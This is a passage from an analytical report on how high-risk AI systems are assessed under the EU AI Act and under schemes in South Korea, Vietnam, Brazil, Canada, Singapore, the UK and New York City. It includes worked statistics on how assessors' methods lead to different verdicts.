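Good design avoids part of the conflict. The company can encrypt the pictures, store them separately, and put only their fingerprints in the chain. When it later deletes the pictures, the chain remains intact, although nobody can repeat those comparisons. Names need more care, because anyone with a list of season-ticket holders could calculate the fingerprint of each name and look for a match. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each name before calculating its fingerprint. The assessor should also test deletion by searching for a picture that should be gone, including in the backups.

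### Which version the certificate covers

The assessor can tie a certificate to one of the stadium system's monthly versions by recording the fingerprints of the model, the program and the default settings, then comparing them with those of the installed copy at the next audit. A version number is weaker evidence because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander note, a software package that silently loads a reduced set of rules is not the component its name and version suggest.

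The legal test for whether a certificate still applies is whether the system has been substantially modified. Matching fingerprints would be too strict a test, because the fingerprint changes even if the company only corrects a spelling mistake in a menu. After a substantial modification, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment, even if the current customer just continues to use the system.

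The definition covers unplanned changes that affect compliance or the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* also covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Recitals are not binding, but the difference may matter little in practice, because a provider cannot know whether an unplanned change affects compliance until it tests the new version.

According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the regulation think tank CERRE, the EU's general guide to product rules does not require manufacturers to repeat tests in a new assessment for aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. If the software company rewrote its face-matching model, the assessor would have to retest accuracy but probably not the deletion of expired bans.

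To illustrate the boundary, CERRE describes a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose employees for promotion, adds their attendance records, and has it analyse videos of candidates. If the initial assessment did not cover these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether only lowering the shortlist cut-off, on a settings page the vendor provides, would count as one.

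The stadium company does much the same when it lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.65. Whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so the stadium company could itself need an assessment by a notified body. CERRE finds no direct duty in the Act to tell the original provider about such a change. The software company can reduce the uncertainty by stating which range of thresholds the assessment covered and logging every change of setting.

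### Retraining and models from other companies

Article 43 expressly exempts planned changes in systems that continue to learn after sale. The stadium's model does not learn by itself, because engineers retrain it each month. Planned retraining should still be exempt, since the definition covers only unplanned changes.

A plan that specifies only "monthly retraining" would permit almost any model. The assessor should ask what kind of data the provider will add, which parts of the model may change, and which tests each version must pass, with what limits. The provider has an incentive to keep the plan vague, because a broad plan lets it avoid later assessments.

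Small changes can also add up. If the company compares each version with the previous one and tolerates a 5% increase in false alerts, the rate could be 80% higher after twelve updates. The company can prevent this by comparing every version with the one the notified body assessed. CERRE suggests a periodic check of whether a series of minor updates has become substantial, but warns about the extra work. CERRE raises this option even though its research series had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from lenient rules on updates.

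Planning for changes is harder when another company makes them. The provider of recruitment software may get little notice that its supplier is replacing the underlying language model, and it cannot describe in advance a model that does not yet exist. However, it can insist on a fixed version, test the replacement before switching, and run the same 200 CVs every week to detect unannounced changes. The Act requires a written agreement between the two companies on information and technical access, but CERRE considers that it largely fails to cover how they should notify each other of modifications.

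An update to one AI system can also make another system less reliable, even if the other system hasn't changed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The alarm system sets its sensitivity according to the first system's risk estimate. When the first provider recalibrates its model under an approved plan, the estimates shift and the alarms may become less reliable. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, so neither provider has to arrange a new assessment. An assessor can ask which outside inputs a system depends on and whether the provider would notice if they changed.

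### When two systems count as the same

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats these disputes as the philosophical problem of when a changed object is still the same object. In one case, an AI system sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak among older people, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy remains stable, but clinicians find the explanations useless and want a full reassessment, while the provider insists that the system is the same.

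Under Ferrario's criterion, a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, its "trustworthiness profile" (the requirements by which people judge whether it works properly) and the level at which it meets those requirements. The new fairness constraints and explanations changed the profile, so this is a new system unless the provider had planned for these changes. Judging by accuracy alone would have favoured the provider.

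Ferrario proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into one indicator, so that a small dip in one of them does not trigger a reassessment. The weakness is that better overall accuracy could then hide a higher error rate for elderly patients. The Act sets its requirements separately, so an assessor should keep a separate limit for each. Ferrario presents the criterion as a way to make reassessment decisions open to inspection and does not claim to have validated it as a compliance procedure.

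He also complains that the Act has no test for whether two stand-alone systems on the market at the same time are the same. He imagines a vendor that offers airports two face recognition systems built on the same models, one faster and much more expensive, which officials consider identical because passengers have to queue anyway. An assessor needs to know whether test results for one system are also valid for the other. The same question arises when a reseller renames a product and a fault then appears in the original.

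Ferrario's checklist for such cases includes the declared purpose, the measures and limits, the current results, and identifiers for the version and configuration. If a second stadium bought the software company's system under another name, identical fingerprints would show that both stadiums run the same model, so a fault in it would affect both. If the fingerprints differed, an assessor would have to compare the other checklist items before relying on the first stadium's tests.

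## How national schemes differ

The same recruitment software faces different checks depending on where an employer uses it. In the EU, its provider will have to assess it from December 2027. In New York City, the employer needs an independent auditor to calculate how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. In South Korea, the special rules may not apply if a human recruiter makes the final decision.

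| Scheme and status | Systems covered | Is assessment compulsory? | Who assesses | How far the method is prescribed | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Listed sensitive uses and AI in regulated products | Yes | The provider, or a notified body for biometrics and many products | Requirements fixed, most tests and limits open | A database entry for most listed uses |
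| South Korea's AI Basic Act; in force since January 2026 | "High-impact" AI in ten listed areas | Safety measures are; impact assessment and certification are not | The provider | Guidelines list procedures | A notice that AI is in use, and outlines of the provider's measures |
| Vietnam's AI law; in force since March 2026 | 46 listed types of system | Yes | The provider or a registered body, depending on the system | By reference to standards and technical rules | The official list of systems |
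| Brazil's Bill 2338; before the lower house in spring 2026 | Listed high-risk uses | It would be | The provider or deployer | Mostly left to regulators | Conclusions of the impact assessment |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making; in force | Decisions by federal departments | Yes | The department, usually with peer reviewers | Fixed questionnaire and score | The answers, and the peer review or a summary |
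| Singapore's AI Verify; voluntary | Any AI the toolkit can test | No | The company or a tester it hires | Software tests and a checklist, no pass mark | Whatever the company chooses |
| UK assurance roadmap; policy, not law | Any AI | No | Private assurance firms | Open | Whatever the client chooses |
| New York City's Local Law 144; enforced since July 2023 | Tools that largely decide hiring or promotion | Yes, every year | An independent auditor | Fixed calculation, no pass mark | A summary with the results |

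### One regulation, several national practices

The EU's row does not show differences between its member states. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to conformity assessment that uses two main examples, a smart insulin pump and a biometric system for recording attendance at work. The guide is one of 16 that came from a Spanish pilot project in which companies worked with officials and outside experts to prepare for the Act. It is not binding, and AESIA offers it as practical help until the harmonised standards are ready.

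The 10 December 2025 version of AESIA's guide reproduces Article 43 as it stood before the 2026 amendment, so a pump manufacturer would not learn from it that the AI Act now also requires an audit of its quality management system. AESIA promised to update the guide after the amendment. The attendance example is also harder to classify than it looks. A terminal that employees look into on arrival would probably not count as remote identification, but corridor cameras that recognise them as they walk past could.

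Each member state also appoints its own assessors. Under Article 28, each state needs a notifying authority to designate and supervise notified bodies, and the state may leave the competence checks to its accreditation body. The bill that the German cabinet adopted in February 2026 gives the Bundesnetzagentur the central role and relies on the accreditation body DAkkS to check competence. The Dutch Accreditation Council, the Dutch counterpart of DAkkS, accredited DEKRA. France, whose accreditation body is Cofrac, planned to divide supervision of the Act among several existing authorities.

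Companies that want a certificate sooner can use voluntary schemes, for which the three countries rely on different professions. The French state laboratory LNE has certified companies' processes for designing, evaluating and maintaining AI since 2021. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes criteria for AI cloud services, which auditors use to write a formal report on a service. Customers cannot rank suppliers by comparing a French certificate with a German report, because the certificate covers a company's processes and the report covers a particular service. Neither brings a presumption of conformity. In the Netherlands, the most prominent work has come from public auditors. The Court of Audit wrote a framework for government algorithms and found in 2022 that only three of the nine it examined met all the basic requirements.

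Regulatory sandboxes could widen these differences. In a sandbox, a national authority supervises a provider while it develops and tests a system for a limited time under an agreed plan. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, examined how the 27 member states were preparing their sandboxes as of June 2025. She warns that authorities may interpret the Act differently and that providers may then choose the most convenient authority, a practice she calls sandbox arbitrage.

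For the stadium system, one authority might accept a test with 300 volunteers filmed ten times each, while another might require 3,000 people. At the end, the authority gives the provider a report that notified bodies across the EU must take into account favourably. The more lenient authority could therefore influence an assessment in another country.

Ahern infers this risk from the design of the Act and early national plans, not from an observed case. She is also concerned that few providers will want to join a sandbox, since it cannot relax the Act's rules or give a presumption of conformity, and providers may worry about confidentiality. The two concerns partly offset each other, because providers have less reason to shop around for a sandbox of limited legal value. Ahern wants to keep national sandboxes but have the Commission and the member states' AI Board coordinate them. The 2026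 amendment changed some of the rules on sandboxes and national authorities, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. AKOS has published its own questions and answers on the changes, so companies still get explanations from national regulators.

### South Korea: who counts as protected

Under South Korea's law, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an AI system is high-impact if it can significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area, such as energy, medical devices, hiring or loans. The government can add areas by decree. The list includes biometric analysis only for criminal investigations and arrests. The stadium system, which needs a notified body in the EU, would probably fall outside the Korean rules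 because the stadium company uses it to enforce its own private bans.

The science ministry then narrowed the category further through guidelines. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) explains that hiring software now counts only if it is fully automated. The ministry said that few systems other than highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify. A provider can ask the ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact.

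The Korean ministry also changed whom the law protects. Suppose one company develops hiring software, a second resells it, and a third uses it to choose between applicants. In the EU, the developer and the hiring company both have duties meant to protect applicants. Under the Korean guidelines, the developer and the reseller have duties to protect the hiring company, which is the "user". Most of these duties do not cover the applicant, who is only an "affected person". An assessor could therefore find that the hiring company received every required explanation without examining how the software treats applicants.

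Park considers this backwards, because a hiring company can protect itself by contract and an applicant cannot. In places, the guidelines also recommend considering affected people, which adds to the confusion. The ministry's reading may not last. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, written before the guidelines, took the law to distinguish developers from deployers much as the EU does. Park thinks this is the better reading and notes that the guidelines do not bind the courts.

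The gap is widest when a company builds AI for its own use. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a bank that screens loan applications with software it developed itself. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the law, including the duty to tell applicants that it uses AI. Kang did not say this argument would succeed, but wanted the law to rule it out (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). It is also unclear whether software that sets insurance premiums or trades shares automatically is high-impact, and how much an AI score must influence an employee's final decision for the system to count as such.

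For systems that qualify, the guidelines divide the provider's duties into 23 items, such as analysing risks, testing, planning for human intervention and keeping documents. Park criticises the guidelines for prescribing broad procedures that take little account of how people use a system. The same items cover lending and self-driving cars, although a rejected borrower needs to know the criteria for the decision, while a car's safety is better explained through test protocols and incident logs. A draft of the implementing decree required providers to post their risk plans, user-protection measures and contact details online, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Outsiders could then see what a provider says it does, but test results would be more informative.

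Independent assessment remains voluntary. Providers of high-impact AI should "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance", as ECIPE puts it. They should also try to assess the impact on fundamental rights, but the ministry cannot fine them if they don't. The law relies instead on a commercial incentive, requiring public bodies to give priority to products that have undergone an impact assessment.

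Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that a further amendment has also had public bodies consider AI products first since 21 July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a draft procedure for confirming which products qualify. If a product can qualify without an impact assessment, providers may have less incentive to carry one out.

The penalties are also small. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), compared with €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the EU's high-risk duties. Fines are mostly on hold during a grace period of at least a year, with exceptions for serious harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

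More changes are likely. On 6 November, South Korea's national AI strategy council decided to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The council's action plan had already called for correcting the Act's structural flaws. Park supports this but is not neutral, having chaired the group whose draft was the model for that part of the plan.

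### Vietnam and Brazil

Vietnam was the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). Digital Policy Alert records that high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use and again after significant changes. A registered or officially recognised body must assess some of these systems, and providers of the others can either do the assessment themselves or hire such a body.

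Under Vietnam's AI law, providers classify their own systems, but they initially had little guidance. The law firm Viet An Law complained that the law lacked clear criteria and assessment tools. The government has since issued a list of 46 high-risk systems, as Vietnam Briefing reported in July in *Vietnam Identifies 46 High-Risk AI Systems Under New AI Law* (2026). A list is easier to apply than Korea's test of significant impact, but it must be updated as new products appear, and it does not specify how many errors an assessor should accept.

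In Vietnam, systems already in use have 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field, according to LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025). The first deadline is in March 2027, so there is little practical experience to judge yet. Vietnam also has a sandbox in which domestic generative AI can receive legal protection during testing, as Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) explains. This gives companies a clearer reason to join than the EU's sandboxes do, though protecting testers from liability can leave others to bear the losses from their mistakes.

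Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate approved in December 2024, resembles the EU's approach in prohibiting some practices and listing high-risk uses. It would require an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems and make the conclusions public, except for trade secrets. Regulators would decide much of the assessment method, so it is too early to say how strict the assessments would be.

### Canada, Singapore and the UK

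Canada has no general AI law. Its bill for private companies, from which Korea took the term "high-impact", lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. But federal departments have followed a directive on automated decisions since 2019. Before using a system to make or support a decision about a person or business, such as whether to approve a benefit claim, a department fills in a questionnaire on the decision, the data and the people affected. The score places the system in one of four levels.

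| Score, as a share of the maximum | Level | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | I | The system may |
| 26–50% | II | The system may |
| 51–75% | III | A human |
| Above 75% | IV | A human |

Systems at level II or above need a peer review. The department can use a university researcher, a government expert or a contractor, among others, and must publish the answers to the questionnaire and at least a plain-language summary of the review. This is unusually open, and it gives outsiders specific answers and findings to dispute.

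A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions may deduct 15% from its risk score. This lowers a score of 54% to about 46% and moves the system from level III to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Because the department answers the questions itself, an optimistic description of its precautions can remove this requirement, which is one of the most important precautions.

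Singapore gives companies testing tools instead of imposing legal duties. AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, combines software tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with a checklist of company processes. The resulting report has no pass or fail grade, so a face recognition company could learn that its system's error rates differ between groups but would have to decide for itself whether the difference matters.

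The toolkit was not designed for generative AI, so Singapore ran a separate trial in 2025 that paired 17 organisations using such systems with 16 specialist testers. Each pair chose which risks to test. One of the main lessons was that deciding what to test is difficult, because it depends heavily on how people will use the system. The trial was good for discovering methods, but results from pairs that tested different risks do not show which system is safest.

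The UK wants to improve the quality of assessors. In September 2025, its government published a roadmap for a profession of independent AI assurance providers, with a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills they need and guidance on the access they should have to systems. It considered professional certification a more promising start than accrediting firms, partly because there are still no agreed standards for the work. This order is reasonable, since firms can only be accredited against a standard. However, companies don't have to hire an assessor, and even a qualified assessor can examine only what the client agrees to show.

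### New York City's prescribed calculation

Local Law 144 gives the auditor much less discretion. An employer in New York City may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. However, the employer or vendor may pay for the audit, and auditors need no accreditation.

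The central figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and the software selects 120 men and 60 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 20/30, or 0.67, for women. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. The employer must publish the ratios, the selection rates, the number of applicants in each group and the source of the data.

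Under Local Law 144, two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, which is an advantage over the EU's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies once it publishes the figure, although it could still face a discrimination claim. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 does not adopt that limit.

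The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. If the software selects three of a group's 15 applicants, the group's rate is 20%, and its impact ratio against a top rate of 30% is 0.67. With one more selection, the ratio rises to 0.89. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but 15 people out of 700 are just above that limit. The law does not require a confidence interval.

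Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large disparity near the top. For example, 400 men and 200 women might apply to an employer that interviews only the 60 highest scorers.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 220 (55%) | 80 (40%) | 0.73 |
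| Get an interview | 54 (13.5%) | 6 (3%) | 0.22 |

The published ratio would be 0.73, although a man is more than four times as likely as a woman to get an interview.

Combining jobs can produce the opposite error, showing a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose 200 men and 50 women apply for warehouse work, and the software selects half of each group. Another 50 men and 200 women apply for office work, and it selects a tenth of each group. The impact ratio is 1 within each job, but across both jobs the software selects 42% of the men and 18% of the women, a ratio of 0.43. The city's rules do not require separate figures for each job, so a reader cannot tell whether the software or the mix of applicants caused the gap.

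The calculation leaves out age and disability, and it does not measure whether the software picks suitable people, so software that selected applicants at random from a large pool would score close to 1. Coverage is also narrow, since the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human conclusions. An employer that weights the software at 30%, an interview at 35% and a written test at 35% needs no audit. The employer initially decides whether its tool is covered.

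### Local fit or a common method

Countries have reasons to differ. A Canadian department can use peer reviewers because the government controls the whole process, which would be harder to arrange for thousands of private companies. Variety also allows experiments. The weakness in New York's rule on median scores may not have been obvious when the rule was drafted, and it is better to find it in one city than in 27 countries. But others can learn from an experiment only if its results are public and comparable, and most of the schemes in the table publish only their procedures or nothing.

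Park argues more generally that rules should depend on context, because a single set of duties for every use of AI tends to duplicate existing law. The distinction between borrowers and self-driving cars supports this. However, Park's argument is mainly that rules should differ between sectors. Korea and Spain could both have separate rules for loans and cars, and those rules could be the same in both countries.

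The EU has more need than the rest of the world for its assessors to work in the same way, because their decisions apply across borders. A provider can choose any notified body and sell the certified system in every member state, so one lenient assessor can affect people across the whole market. A lenient Korean guideline mainly affects people in Korea. Uniform testing also saves companies money, because they do not have to repeat the same test for each country, and customers can compare two suppliers only if both measured the same thing.

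Bisconti and Galisai propose that sectors use common tests but set separate limits, an approach that could also work between countries. Park recommends that governments rely on international standards for detail instead of keeping legal duties vague. The Korean ministry has moved in that direction by announcing that it will adapt its impact assessment guideline once the EU publishes its template. For the stadium system, Spain and Korea could both count false alerts per visitor under the same test conditions, then openly set different limits on how many innocent people a steward may stop.

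## What happens when assessors use different methods

Suppose the stadium system misses 4% of banned people, which meets the acceptance criterion of 5%, but the assessors don't know the true rate. Two assessors each put 200 volunteers on the ban list, send them past the cameras and count the misses. The lenient assessor passes the system if it misses at most 5% of the volunteers. The strict assessor passes it only if the 95% upper confidence limit for the miss rate is below 5%, meaning so few misses would be unlikely if the true rate were 5% or more.

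The lenient assessor allows up to ten misses, which is 5% of 200. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* misses in 200 independent trials is C(200, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 200. With *p* = 0.04, the chances of zero to ten misses add up to 82%.

The strict assessor can allow at most four misses. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the chance of four or fewer misses would be 2.6%, and the chance of five or fewer would be 6.2%. For a 95% confidence limit, that chance must be at most 5%. A system with a true miss rate of 4% would have four or fewer misses 9.5% of the time.

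| True miss rate | Lenient assessor passes it (up to 10 misses) | Strict assessor passes it (up to 4 misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | More than 99% of the time | 63% |
| 4% | 82% | 10% |
| 6% | 34% | Less than 1% |

Even if both assessors looked at the same 200 results, they would reach opposite verdicts whenever the system missed five to ten people. A system with a true miss rate of 4% would do so 72% of the time.

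Neither assessor has made a mistake. The strict one almost never passes a system that is too inaccurate, but it also fails nine out of ten systems as good as this one. The AI Act does not specify which error is worse. A larger test would remove most of the disagreement. With 5,000 volunteers, the lenient assessor would pass the 4% system almost every time and the strict one about 96% of the time, but the test would require paying for 25 times as many volunteers.

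### How unequal methods do harm

A software company that knows both rules has a reason to choose the lenient assessor, even if it believes its system is good. No one has documented how often companies do this, but there is better evidence that assessors differ. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), a review of medical device controls, reported signs that notified bodies' assessments differed significantly in quality and depth, and the bodies acknowledged these differences. The Commission warned that this could distort competition, but it did not report how many manufacturers had switched to a more lenient body.

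The law makes a lenient certificate valid across the whole EU market. Careful assessors may also lose business, because a strict assessor has to fail most of its customers or charge them for a much larger test. This is a plausible inference from the incentives. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about New York City's hiring law. They raised a related concern that auditors often depend on developers for access to data, which may favour auditors who present the system in a good light.

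The best-documented harm is that nobody can compare the results, and most of the evidence for it comes from New York.

### Local Law 144: one formula, many readings

Auditors have calculated New York's impact ratio in different ways, even though it is a simple comparison of each group's selection rate with the highest group's. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 published bias audits by 11 auditors and found that 54% contained at least one ratio above 1, which should be impossible because no group can have a higher rate than the highest. The main cause was that auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

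Suppose an employer's software selects 180 of 600 white applicants (30%), 100 of 400 Black applicants (25%) and 6 of 15 Native Hawaiian applicants (40%). The auditor may leave out the Native Hawaiian applicants' results because they make up less than 2% of the data. An auditor who still uses their 40% rate as the comparison gets a ratio of 0.63 for Black applicants, which is below the four-fifths (0.8) warning level, while one who uses the white applicants' 30% gets 0.83, which is above it.

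The choice of data matters even more. About 75% of the audit reports used records of real applicants and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the rest used. Some auditors had generated the test scores at random, which gives every group about the same result whatever the software does. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, and some employers' audits contained identical figures that seemed to come from the same analysis. A job applicant reading such an audit cannot tell how much of it concerns the employer in question.

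Most audits also lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. In the earlier example, the software selected 120 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women, a ratio of 0.67. Suppose there were another 100 applicants whose sex nobody recorded, and all of them were women. If the software rejected them all, the women's rate would be 60/400, or 15%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 160/400, or 40%. Since the men's rate is 30%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.33.

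Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants without data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the applicants with data, the share fell to 28%, which is still large.

Nothing in these documents proves that an auditor chose a method to make a client look good, but it would not be hard to do. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Others said that auditors still guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names, which the city's rules prohibit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access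 the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

Outsiders also cannot easily find out how many employers comply. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs was not covered. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit needed one. They note that employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, since a discrimination claim could cost far more than the fine. The published audits may therefore look better than the unpublished ones.

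The clearest comparison of methods comes from the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Because both groups reviewed the same documents, the difference in procedure is the most likely explanation.

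The figure of 17 counts potential violations, and the department declined to investigate them all fully. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list the subjects as audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They do not give a breakdown, which matters because a missing web page is less worrying than invented data. Their firm also performs these audits for clients. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. By November 2026 it had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions were among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

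The New York evidence applies fairly well to the EU, though assessors there could disagree either more or less than those in New York. They have more room to differ because the AI Act prescribes far less of the calculation than Local Law 144 does, at least until the standards are complete. But a notified body must prove its competence before a member state designates it, whereas anyone without a financial interest could audit hiring software in New York. That safeguard does not apply to hiring software in the EU, which the provider assesses itself.

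### Breast implants and notified bodies

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared to its notified body, TÜV Rheinland. Up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP's silicone implants, which were on sale in nearly every EU country. According to the European Commission's 2014 review, nobody discovered the fraud until 2010 because no laboratory tested the implants and notified bodies always announced their audits in advance. Reports of unusually frequent ruptures led the French regulator to investigate.

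Another notified body might well have missed the fraud too, which weakens the case as evidence about unequal methods. According to the Commission, no notified body had ever used its power to make unannounced visits. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the EU's Court of Justice later ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect without warning. French courts disagreed about how much checking was enough. TÜV Rheinland points to a January 2021 judgment in which the Versailles appeal court found no fault in its work, but a Paris appeal court ruled against it in similar proceedings.

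Undercover tests come closer to showing a difference between assessors. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as a manufacturer and approached notified bodies about a fictitious hip implant modelled on one that had been recalled. Some seemed willing to approve it. The reporters were looking for lenient bodies and never put an implant on the market, so their investigation shows that a manufacturer could shop around, but it doesn't show how many manufacturers did.

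In response, the EU began in 2013 to send experts from the Commission and other member states to examine notified bodies alongside the national authority. They carried out 25 voluntary joint assessments in 23 countries by November 2014, according to the European Commission, and such assessments became mandatory for new designations. Authorities suspended some bodies or limited what they could assess, and one body lost the right to issue certificates, the news site EU Reporter wrote. At another, a check of 689 certificates led to the suspension of 45 and the withdrawal of 18, about 9% in total. This share cannot be generalized to all notified bodies, because authorities ordered such checks where they had already found serious shortcomings.

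Clinica's *EU notified body joint assessments* reports that the inspectors also found bodies that could not show their staff were qualified. A later Commission report concluded that the joint assessments had helped countries interpret the designation criteria in the same way. The Commission was judging its own programme, and its conclusion about who may become a notified body does not establish that two such bodies would now reach the same verdict on the same implant.

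The number of notified bodies for medical devices has fallen. Medical Xpress' *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal* (2013) counted about 80, and a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) covered all 53 designated under the current device regulations. The inspections probably explain part of the fall, but the rules for designation also became stricter, and the United Kingdom left the EU.

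The most relevant lesson for AI is that PIP cheated by changing the product after the assessment. A software company could swap the stadium's model in minutes without buying any materials, but an assessor could also detect the swap much more easily, by comparing the installed model's fingerprint with the one on record. The lesson about joint inspections is less comforting, because for stand-alone biometric systems the AI Act leaves the examination of a future notified body to the national authority. The Commission and other member states then have a short period to object, but the Act does not require them to send experts to take part in the examination.

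### How laboratories measure disagreement

No published study seems to have had several independent assessors examine the same high-risk AI system. Singapore's trial paired each organisation with one tester, and NIST is a single tester examining many algorithms. The New York comparison involved two reviewers, but they read documents about AI systems and did not test any.

Laboratories that test blood, water or steel have a routine method for this. An organiser sends identical samples to several laboratories, and each measures its sample more than once. The organiser then splits the total variance of the results into two parts:

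s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r² is the variance between repeated measurements in the same laboratory, s_L² is the variance between laboratories, and s_R² is the variance to expect in a measurement from a randomly chosen laboratory.

Suppose four laboratories each measure the stadium system's miss rate twice, with about 4,000 volunteers each time.

| Laboratory | First result | Second result | Average |
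|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| B | 3.5% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| C | 6.1% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| D | 4.2% | 4.4% | 4.3% |

When a laboratory has two results, their variance is half the squared difference between them. The variances for the four laboratories are 0.08, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02, and their average, s_r², is 0.09. The variance of the four laboratory averages is 1.29, but part of that comes from noise within each laboratory. Because each average is the mean of two results, the organiser subtracts half of 0.09, which leaves about 1.24 for s_L². The total, s_R², is about 1.33, so differences between laboratories account for 93% of the variance.

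Laboratory C could repeat its test many times without noticing that its results differ from the other laboratories', because its own results agree with each other. Its mock concourse may be darker than the others, but it may also be the only realistic one, in which case the other three laboratories are wrong. The formula measures only how far laboratories differ, so an organiser also needs samples with a known answer to determine which of them is right.

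An AI version would be easier in one respect, because copies of a model are identical and cost nothing. The organiser would fix the software version and threshold and give every assessor a copy. It could plant faults, such as the optional expiry date that keeps old bans on the list, or a false error rate in the instructions. Some systems should have no serious faults, because otherwise an assessor that failed every system would get a perfect score.

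The organiser would also have to decide who supplies the test footage. If everyone uses the same footage, the comparison tests little more than whether the assessors can run the software. If they collect their own, it also tests their choices of camera height, lighting and volunteers, which probably cause most of the disagreement. Doing both would separate the effect of collecting the footage from the effect of running the software.

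The assessors should report their verdicts as well as their measurements, since the lenient and strict assessors disagreed about identical results. Raw agreement between verdicts can overstate how consistent assessors are, because they would agree on some systems by chance. Suppose two assessors each pass 80 of 100 systems and give the same verdict on 80. If they had decided at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). A common measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

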